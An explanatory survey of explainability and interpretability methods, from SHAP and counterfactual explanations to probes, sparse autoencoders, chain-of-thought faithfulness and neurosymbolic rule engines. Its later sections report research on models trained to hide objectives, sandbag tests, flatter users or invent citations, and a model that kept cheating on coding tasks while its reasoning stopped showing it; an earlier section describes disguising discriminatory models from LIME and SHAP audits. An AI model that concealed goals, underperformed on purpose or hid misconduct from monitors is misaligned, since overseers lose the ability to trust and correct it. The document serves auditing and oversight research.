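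With two facts there are only two orderings. In the bank's case, the average refusal risk is 0.2 with neither fact known, 0.5 with only the missed payment known, 0.3 with only the short job tenure known, and 0.9 with both. Learning about the missed payment raises the risk by 0.3 if it comes first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and by 0.6 if it comes second (from 0.3 to 0.9). Its share is the average of the two increases, 0.45. Job tenure adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The shares add up to 0.7, the gap between this applicant's 0.9 and the average of 0.2. The bank would give the missed payment as the main reason in its letter.

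Now suppose the bank runs the same calculation with a different reference population, in which most people have missed a payment.

| | First reference population | Second reference population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither fact known | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only the missed payment known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the short job tenure known | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Both known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Share of the missed payment** | **0.45** | **0.10** |
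| **Share of the job tenure** | **0.25** | **0.40** |

The ranking reverses, and the letter would now give job tenure as the main reason, even though the network, the applicant and the decision are the same. Most people in this comparison group have also missed payments, so a missed payment explains little of the applicant's difference from their average. Both letters would be correct answers to slightly different questions, but an applicant who reads only one can't tell which question the bank asked.

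SHAP is appealing largely because of a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing a model's output among the input facts has three properties: the shares add up to the output's difference from the average, a missing fact gets nothing, and a fact's share never falls when a change to the model increases that fact's contribution. But the proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for a fact to be unknown, which includes choosing a reference population.

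Exact calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the number of sets doubles with every additional fact and passes a million at 20 facts. Programs therefore use a sample of the sets. They also commonly treat the facts as independent when filling in unknown ones, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job.

### Counterfactual explanations

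In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a letter tells an applicant that the bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. Wachter and her colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and thought none of this required explaining the model's internal logic.

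To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants and d is the distance between the real input and the altered one. The program keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. The remaining freedom goes into keeping the change small.

The distance measure determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. If incomes typically differ from the median by £6,000 and job tenure by three years, a £3,000 raise counts as 0.5 and three more years in the job count as 1. Explanations found with this measure tend to change only a few inputs, which keeps them short.

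They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a plain distance measure, the program calculated that one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4, to get an average predicted grade. It also returned fractional and negative values for race. After the researchers rescaled the distances and allowed only the two race values in the data, the results made sense. For three white students, only the exam score changed. For both Black students, the closest counterfactual combined a higher exam score with being white.

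That is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But the researchers warn that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race, such as one in a letter about income, does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the things a decision depends on.

A counterfactual can also describe the model accurately but be of no practical use to the applicant. As with the scorecard, an applicant who moves to a better-paid job can lose their job tenure, and a search that treats inputs as independent does not account for this.

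### Does the explanation depend on the model?

A basic test of any explanation is whether it changes when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. Most methods for producing these maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

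One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing the network had learned is left. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. Both versions produced maps that stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in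 its maps after several stages of randomisation, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted such a map even though the network had lost much of what it had learned.

Later work showed that whether a method fails the test depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image model, found that the maps changed considerably after randomisation, and concluded that they show what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong, because passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. A faithful explanation must do so, but a map that does can still highlight the wrong pixels.

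### Discriminatory models that look harmless

LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company that knows a regulator will use one of these methods could exploit this to hide its model's discrimination.

The company trains a second model to tell real applications from artificial ones, which is fairly easy because random changes produce odd combinations of facts. It then writes a program that uses the discriminatory model when an input looks real and a harmless model when it looks artificial. LIME and SHAP mostly receive answers from the harmless model, while the discriminatory model judges every real applicant.

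The researchers tried this on data about COMPAS defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants. For the COMPAS data, their discriminatory model labelled every Black defendant high-risk and nobody else. After they added the disguise, LIME ranked a meaningless made-up input as the most important for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool, but the disguise still kept race out of first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the harmless branch used two made-up inputs. The version built to fool SHAP also reproduced the discriminatory model's predictions for only 91% of defendants, compared with 100% for the version built to fool LIME.

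Disguises designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, which suggests using both. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and found combinations of the two methods that detect the bias substantially better than either alone. These combinations help against existing attacks, but a company that knew which one the regulator used could presumably design a disguise for it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) also reproduced the attack, with disguised models that still decided on the protected characteristic alone.

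Better explanation methods also seem to have limits. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that companies can make an unfair model look fair even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations and does not inspect the model directly.

However, the disguise is useful to the company only if the model still discriminates against real people. An auditor who ignored the explanations and counted high-risk labels by race, as ProPublica did, would see that discrimination.

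### Disagreement between methods

Even when people use these methods honestly, the methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 of them (84%) had encountered such disagreements. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

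The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures was the share of top inputs that two methods place at the same rank. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to less than a tenth of the top words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods rated patches or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both rated patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically none.

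Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a linear model multiplies the debt ratio by 1.5, and the applicant's ratio of 0.30 equals the average. The gradient for debt is 1.5, because borrowing more would change the applicant's score. The SHAP value is 1.5 × (0.30 − 0.30) = 0, because debt explains none of the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

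Few people seem to choose an explanation method by working out which question they want answered. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the explanation methods agree more often. That could make a developer's work less confusing, but this agreement would be weak evidence for an auditor, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

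### What the numbers cannot establish

Applicants often want to know whether raising or lowering an input would help them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot in general predict this better than random guessing.

When a model predicts risk from income alone, income's SHAP value is the whole difference between the applicant's risk and the average. If the applicant's risk is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the value is 0.2. Two models that share these figures give the same value, even if a higher income would raise the applicant's risk in one and lower it in the other. The value measures how the applicant's risk compares with the average, but not which way it would move if their income changed.

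The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference from the average, and an input that affects the output independently of the others must get the same share as it would alone. Take any test that uses only such a method's output to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near the applicant, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Its sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second claim when it is true, and its specificity is the probability of keeping the first when that is true. The theorem states that

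specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

when each is measured on the model where the test does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, for example. It is also a worst-case result, so the methods might work better on real networks. To check this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and examined 20 cases per dataset. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at finding which direction of change would help and at detecting whether an input mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but none of the methods did well on images.

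Their alternative is to query the model many times near the case in question. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in some inputs can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output cannot jump too steeply. Five queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting this for a single input, according to the researchers' formula. Ten inputs that might act in combination require about 20,000 queries. A computer can handle that many, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

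*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated, but that scores for groups of inputs can succeed.

João Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who works on logic-based explanations, has a different objection to SHAP. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) describes a 2024 result by Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang that exact SHAP scores can give the most importance to an irrelevant input and none to a critical one. More sampling would not fix this, because the scores are already exact.

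For example, an imaginary bank charges 9% interest to everyone in a government loan scheme. Outside the scheme, it charges 10% to people with short job tenure and 6% to everyone else. A customer with short job tenure who is in the scheme pays 9%, and the scheme alone determines that rate.

If the four possible types of customer are equally common, the average rate is 8.5%. It is 9% for people in the scheme and 9.5% for people with short tenure. Scheme membership raises the expected rate by 0.5 points if it is considered first and lowers it by 0.5 points if it is considered second, so its SHAP value, the average of these two changes, is 0. Job tenure adds 1 point if it is considered first and nothing if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is 0.5. The SHAP values therefore attribute this customer's entire difference from the average rate to job tenure, which had no effect on the customer's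 rate.

The scheme does push the rate both up and down relative to the average, and SHAP's zero reports this correctly, but a customer would probably not read "scheme: 0" that way. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* proposes a corrected score, linked to logic-based explanations that identify which facts are enough to determine an output. Its experiments revealed flaws in both the earlier definitions of SHAP scores and the widely used SHAP software. The correction will probably be easier to apply to small models, since checking whether a set of facts determines a large neural network's output can be very slow.

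### When the explainer has an interest in the result

A bank that refuses a loan usually also chooses how to explain the refusal. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post hoc explanations are unsuitable here, because the bank has many to choose from and wants one that nobody can contest. Most of the laws that might require explanations, covered in a later section, are meant for situations like this.

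Even without a disguise like Slack's, the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference population and the model itself. In one of the researchers' tests, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where they agreed. In another, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

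Counterfactuals leave just as much room for choice. For a common type of model trained on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. A bank could tell an applicant about the one involving income and omit the one involving nationality without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats this as a distinct form of manipulation and notes that existing ways of detecting misleadingly fair explanations cannot eliminate the problem in general.

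A regulator could prevent the switch in the Shapley example by prescribing a method and a reference population in advance. Bordt and colleagues would answer that no method is objectively correct. That is right, but a rule can be useful without being the only correct one, as accounting standards are. Their stronger point is that the bank would still control the model, and small changes to the model can alter the explanations while leaving nearly all the decisions unchanged.

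They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. The evidence from Slack and Bilodeau supports this, and Wachter and colleagues had already written that large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias. However, a refused applicant usually can't query the model. A counterfactual gives them a specific claim that someone else could check by rerunning the application. A letter that mentions a missed payment can also reveal that the bank has the wrong person's record.

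Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to cases involving conflicts of interest. They accept that the same methods help developers find faults in their own models, since developers have no reason to mislead themselves. In an example from the original LIME paper, a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism was right 94% of the time on posts it had not trained on. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, and the classifier would probably have done badly on text from other sources.

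Even a developer with good intentions can be misled by a saliency map that doesn't depend on the model's weights, or by a SHAP value of zero for an input that matters. But developers can check an explanation. For example, they can delete the word "Posting" from a few hundred messages, run the classifier again and count how many answers change.

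## Looking inside neural networks and reading their stated reasons

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. An auditor who has a copy of a neural network can also examine the numbers inside it as it runs. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives anyone who can see the text what looks like the model's own explanation.

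### Why single weights carry no readable meaning

The effect of a weight depends on the weights that come after it. Suppose one unit in the bank's network multiplies the number of missed payments by 0.8 and another multiplies it by 0.5. The next layer calculates the refusal risk as the first unit's output minus 1.6 times the second's. The two effects cancel (0.8 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 0), so missed payments don't affect the risk. Someone who looked up only the first two weights would wrongly conclude that the network penalises missed payments.

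Researchers therefore mostly study *activations*, the numbers that units output while the network processes a particular input. Activations are also hard to interpret one at a time. In a layer with two units, a missed payment might add 2 to the first activation and 1 to the second, while short job tenure adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. An applicant with both problems produces (3, 3), and neither number represents just one problem. But each problem can be detected from the two numbers together. For example, doubling the first activation, subtracting the second and dividing by 3 gives 1 for every applicant with a missed payment and 0 for everyone else.

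Researchers call a pattern such as (2, 1), spread across several units, a *direction*. Real networks have far more numbers to search. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small language model, produces 3,584 numbers in each of its 28 layers for every token (a word or part of a word).

### Probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations. Its developer runs the network on inputs with known labels, such as applicants with and without missed payments, records the activations h, and fits a formula such as p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a new input, p is the estimated probability that the label applies. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a perfect probe shows only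 that a layer contains the information, which doesn't by itself explain the network's behaviour because later layers may not use it.

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for directions without labels. It is a small separate network that turns activations v into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild v from the list. The training objective, as Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, give it, is to minimise

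‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where v̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises the total size of the numbers in z, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each position in z is a *feature*. People or language models name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The objective rewards short descriptions, which need not match human concepts. If every feature's direction has a length of 1, a common choice, describing (3, 3) as a missed payment plus short tenure incurs a penalty of 4.47λ, while using a single feature for both problems together incurs 4.24λ. When the two problems usually occur together, the autoencoder may never learn to separate them. Autoencoders can also miss concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on an image-recognition network, and it lacked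 27% of the concepts in one list related to its own training images and 45% of those in another. Developers usually report how much of the variation in the activations an autoencoder can rebuild, but this does not measure how much of the network's behaviour it captures, because a small error in the activations might change the network's answer.

A newer method replaces the list of features with ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions preserve 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but they also contain many false details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The researchers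 trust broad themes more than specific details, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

An *attribution graph* is a diagram that traces how a model got from a particular prompt to a particular output. To make one, a program replaces parts of the network with more readable, feature-based components, then calculates how much each active feature contributed to later ones. Anthropic researchers used this method on Claude Haiku 3.5 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and found that the model was already representing possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

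*Steering* changes activations instead of reading them. Someone picks a direction d and a strength α, replaces h with h + αd while the model runs, and sees how the output changes. Subtracting (2, 1) from the applicant's (3, 3) leaves (1, 2), so the later layers receive the activations for an applicant with short tenure and no missed payment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of the couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the change into a direction and steered the model with it, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Steering gives better evidence of causes than probing does, but a direction that can change the output under steering may play little part in the model's normal operation.

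### Searching for a planted behaviour

Nobody knows the true causes of most of what a language model does, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found them. Researchers get around this by training a behaviour into a model and checking whether investigators who haven't been told what it is can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training. The model was trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of such programs, including giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. Three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' tools included sparse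 autoencoders, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success on this task in earlier work depended heavily on access to the training data. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a success rate.

Investigators did worse in a British experiment described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One group trained five models, two of which hid part of their ability during tests, and a second group had 160 person-hours to identify those two. The second group classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, compared with the two or three expected from coin tosses. Probes had correctly pointed to one of the models that hid ability and did better than questioning, but they also raised false alarms,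 and the investigators found them hard to trust.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of tools. The researchers trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

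| Tools | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many generated prompts for the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

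The three best sets of tools used a second language model to produce varied prompts in bulk, and none needed access to the target's activations. Internal tools helped mainly with the easiest of four groups of models, where five of them averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. In the two groups trained most effectively against confessing, they did 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points worse than chat.

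This was partly because the investigator agent did not always follow up on what the autoencoder found. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. In another case, the agent identified a model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, in 8 when the autoencoder was added, and in 15 with generated prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve, and investigators much more capable than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

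Text descriptions of activations have done better in one test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a model with the same hidden objective as in the 2025 contest. Agents given the descriptions could identify the objective without seeing any training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions mainly helped the agents connect an odd habit, such as adding chocolate, to its cause. They did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

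Auditors can also test for a hidden behaviour by training the model further. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form tends to pick it up with fewer changes. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, this behaviour reached 64% of its level with all of them free, while two other behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original model they were based on. But the auditor has to guess which behaviour to test for. The researchers also chose *AuditBench* models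 that showed their behaviours fairly clearly, and they did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same few harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often. How easily internal tools found a habit still depended strongly on the method, and habits they blended into a model's ordinary training were often among the hardest to find. A tool's success on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a commercial model.

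### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on odd behaviours that arose naturally. They collected 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, had an AI agent pick out surprising behaviour, and then edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's misleading input names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

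The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It reached an AUROC of 0.814 over 1,294 predictions about Gemma using the conversation alone. It scored between 0.808 and 0.812 when given one of three tools for looking inside Gemma (a sparse autoencoder, text descriptions, or a model trained to answer questions about activations). GPT-5.5 did not benefit from the tools either, and text descriptions reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654. This negative result is fairly credible because several of the researchers had helped develop the tools.

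The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Text descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they leave traces unrelated to the current prompt, which an investigator can spot as out of place. They also looked at four published cases in which text descriptions had helped researchers find a cause, and argue that someone could plausibly have guessed each cause from the behaviour alone.

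As with SHAP, the practical lesson for an auditor who can query a model is to change the input and rerun the model. A full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars. Internal tools matter more for questions that changing the input cannot settle cleanly, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it, but nobody can easily check the tools on those questions.

### Does understanding allow correction?

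An overseer might hope to fix a model's mistakes using a tool that finds what the model represents internally. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described something hazardous. Steerling-8B, which routes information through 33,732 named medical concepts (a concept bottleneck, covered in the next section), detected 51 of the hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65. But probes on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

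The researchers tried four ways of using this internal information to improve answers. The table shows each method's best result, except for the second row, which is a control. In the first two rows, the best setting was to switch the concepts off.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard-related concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
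| Random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Patching and steering both added a direction calculated from the difference between detected and missed hazards. Each lost as many detections as it gained at normal strength and produced a net gain only at high strength.

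The study describes a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen represents and what it does, but that figure is hard to defend. It subtracts a detection rate (45%) from an AUROC (98.2%), and the two measure different things. The way the researchers assembled the data may also have made the probes' task easier. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only which source a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

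Qwen may have caught many of the hazards it was recorded as missing. The program that checked its answers searched for urgent phrases and overlooked some recommendations in the third person, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raises Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. That adds about 40 hazards, or about half of the 79 errors that the interventions were supposed to correct.

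The autoencoder's zero result is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 sets of activations, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is not very sparse. Their results still show that an overseer who can read a model's internal signal can't necessarily use it to control the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, which seems sensible because the probe only has to detect the problem.

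Image models show a similar gap between reading and control. Kulkarni and colleagues scored all 65,536 features of their autoencoder on readability, meaning how well each matched a human concept, and on steering, meaning whether forcing the feature on made a connected language model name that concept when shown a blank image. About 19% of the features were above average on both measures, 20% only on readability, 25% only on steering, and 36% on neither. If the two measures were unrelated, about 17% of features would be above average on both by chance. The actual figure is barely higher, so an overseer can infer very little from a feature's readability about whether it will work as a control.

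Correcting a model's behaviour can work when researchers have planted that behaviour themselves. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert. An autoencoder found features that matched the objectives. The behaviour appeared on every test prompt before the researchers suppressed these features and on none afterwards. Suppression could also make answers generic, so the researchers recommend it for diagnosis rather than as a finished repair.

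### Testing the reasoning that models write

A language model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, can affect its answer because each new token depends on the text so far. But other influences can affect the answer through the model's activations without appearing in the text. The reasoning can therefore be sensible and relevant and still leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers test for this by planting a hint. They ask a question, record the answer, and then ask again with an addition such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers, on questions that the model otherwise gets right, and calculates

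faithfulness = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If 200 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of them, the score is 25%. Starting from correct answers makes it less likely that the model would have made the same mistake anyway.

The test goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was option A. Cues like this reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks, and the models justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments that did not mention the cue. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* with models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7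 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Training that rewarded correct final answers raised the rate of acknowledgement at first, but it soon levelled off.

Research from 2026 suggests that no single percentage can describe the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the score depends on where in the prompt the cue appears and how it is worded. The difficulty of using the hint also matters. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared hints that state the answer with hints that require a calculation to find it. Across eleven models, it confirmed an earlier finding that reasoning stays informative when the hint requires a calculation. A model can copy a stated answer without mentioning it, but it usually needs to write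 out the steps of a calculation, where a reader can see them.

Hint tests are also narrow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They also found unfaithful reasoning when they gave reasoning models everyday prompts that contained no planted hints. Other researchers alter the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on the written reasoning.

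Asking a model to explain itself afterwards doesn't avoid these problems. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and their predictions improved. But each model learned to predict the other's behaviour just as well from the same kind of data, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model has better access to its own workings than an outside observer does.

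### Written reasoning as a tool for oversight

A model's written reasoning can reveal misconduct even when it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that overseers should search this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and accept that they will miss some cases. The results on difficult hints support this. An AI agent carrying out a complicated, many-step fraud probably has to write some of the steps down, and a monitor that catches even part of this is useful alongside other checks. OpenAI finds that models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor now, but warns that this may change.

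The argument is weaker for the bank. Suppose it uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model is more likely to refuse an applicant because of their postcode, which is a proxy for ethnicity. The postcode can influence the model without any written calculation, just as the model can copy a stated answer without one. The reasoning might mention the missed payment but not the postcode, so an auditor looking for discrimination still has to change the postcode, rerun the application and count refusals.

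Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) observed that a model under strong pressure of this kind continued to cheat on programming tasks, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice" when other considerations are equal. It calls monitoring a fragile capability that future design choices could easily destroy.

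Some training might make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. *CRoS* rewards a model when its reasoning affects its answer, and reports gains in both accuracy and faithfulness. Rewarding this causal link is safer than rewarding agreeable wording, but a model trained to do well on particular tests could still leave out influences that those tests don't cover.

An overseer reading a finished model's reasoning usually can't tell which of these pressures shaped it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers run standard tests of how monitorable their models' reasoning is and publish the results where appropriate. Developers could also disclose whether they ever rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. Without that information, a transcript with no sign of misbehaviour might mean either that the model behaved well or that its training removed the evidence.

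## Combining neural networks with explicit rules and checks

A network's activations and written reasoning give an overseer incomplete evidence about what the network is doing. Designers can depend less on that evidence by giving part of the work to explicit rules. Rules can check or restrict the network's output, or the network can translate a situation into symbols, such as "missed payment: yes", which a rule engine then uses to make the decision.

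*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) counts a system as a hybrid only if symbols with defined meanings take a direct part in training or in producing the output. A chatbot that turns a question into a formal query and runs it against encoded rules meets this test. Looking up the relevant statute before answering is not enough, because the language model can still misapply it.

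### A network that feeds a rule engine

During the pandemic, the Danish government published guidance for people who had been in close contact with someone with Covid-19. Many people were unsure how to apply it to themselves, and some waited for hours on a telephone helpline. Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, describe a prototype assistant that applies the guidance in conversation. The 11 pages became a graph of activities, with rules about which must come first, which become obligatory and which no longer apply. The assistant then works as follows:

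1. The rule engine works out which questions are open and selects one, such as whether the user lives with the infected person.
2. The user picks an option or types a reply. A language model receives any typed reply, together with the open questions and their permitted answers.
3. The language model returns a value for the current question, and sometimes values for other questions that the reply also answers. It turns "No way, it is my neighbor" into "No".
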